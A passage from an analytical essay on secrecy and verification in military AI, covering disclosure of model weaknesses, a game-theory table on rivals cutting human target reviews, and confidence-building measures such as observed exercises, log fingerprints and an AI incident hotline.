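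The best military argument against a fixed disclosure date is that some weaknesses outlast it. A flaw in a model may survive several updates, and a satellite may stay in orbit for 15 years. The rule could exempt a weakness until an independent engineer confirms that it is gone, and still require everything else to be published on time. Without the independent engineer, the department that wants the secrecy would also decide when it ends.

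More openness about procedure carries even less security risk. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, published a compendium of several countries' weapons reviews in 2017, and the ICRC encourages states to share their experience of conducting them. Publishing a procedure may expose a military to uncomfortable criticism from foreign lawyers, but it doesn't show an adversary where a sensor is weak.

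### When rivals can't check each other

Secrecy also affects how rival armed forces behave towards each other. Satellite images can show how many missile launchers a country has, but not how long an officer spends checking a target. An inspector who sees a person approving every shot can't know whether the crew will switch to automatic firing after she leaves.

This uncertainty gives even a cautious government a reason to shorten its own checks. Suppose a government mainly wants to protect its headquarters from a surprise attack, and expects to succeed 95% of the time if its rival reviews targets carefully. If the rival has cut its reviews and can strike faster, the figure falls to 60% when the government keeps its slow checks and 85% when it cuts them. The government considers the extra mistaken strikes from hasty reviews as bad as losing ten percentage points of protection.

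| | Rival keeps its checks | Rival has cut its checks |
|---|---|---|
| Government keeps its checks | 95 | 60 |
| Government cuts its checks | 95 − 10 = 85 | 85 − 10 = 75 |

The government would keep its checks if it knew that its rival was keeping its own. If p is the chance that the rival has cut its checks, keeping them is worth 95 − 35p to the government and cutting them is worth 85 − 10p, so keeping them is better only while p is below 40%. If p is 50%, the government cuts its checks, which gives a rival with the same worries more reason to cut its own. Both could end up with 75, though each would have preferred the 95 it would get if both kept their checks.

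Better information helps only governments with preferences like these. A government that wants to strike first would gain from being faster no matter what its rival did, and proof that the rival was slow might tempt it to attack.

When Central Command advertises how quickly it can decide, it may deter an enemy, but it also makes the problem worse by giving that enemy a reason to believe p is high. A government that wants both deterrence and reassurance could instead advertise how many of its forces would survive an attack, because forces that can survive give it time to check.

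The 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on incidents at sea set rules for ships and aircraft operating close together, and the two navies met regularly to discuss incidents. A similar agreement on military AI would be harder to verify. A captain could see whether the other ship kept its distance, but officers using AI would accept or reject targets on classified networks that the other side cannot observe.

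Confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to reduce suspicion, can still supply weaker evidence. Governments could publish which decisions need human approval and invite observers to an exercise where staff must find planted errors. Observers would learn that the staff can reject bad advice, but not whether they would do so in a war. In 2020, SIPRI recommended more transparency and measures of this kind to nuclear-armed states.

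Rivals could also exchange fingerprints of their logs without exchanging the logs. After an accidental strike, the side responsible could open the relevant entries to show that a person had approved the wrong target and had not ordered a wider attack. The other side would know that nobody had rewritten those entries since the strike, but it would still have to consider whether someone had staged them beforehand.

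A quick message may matter more in the first minutes. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September could carry a message that a system had malfunctioned and no further strikes were coming. The recipient couldn't verify it at once, but would soon see whether more missiles followed.
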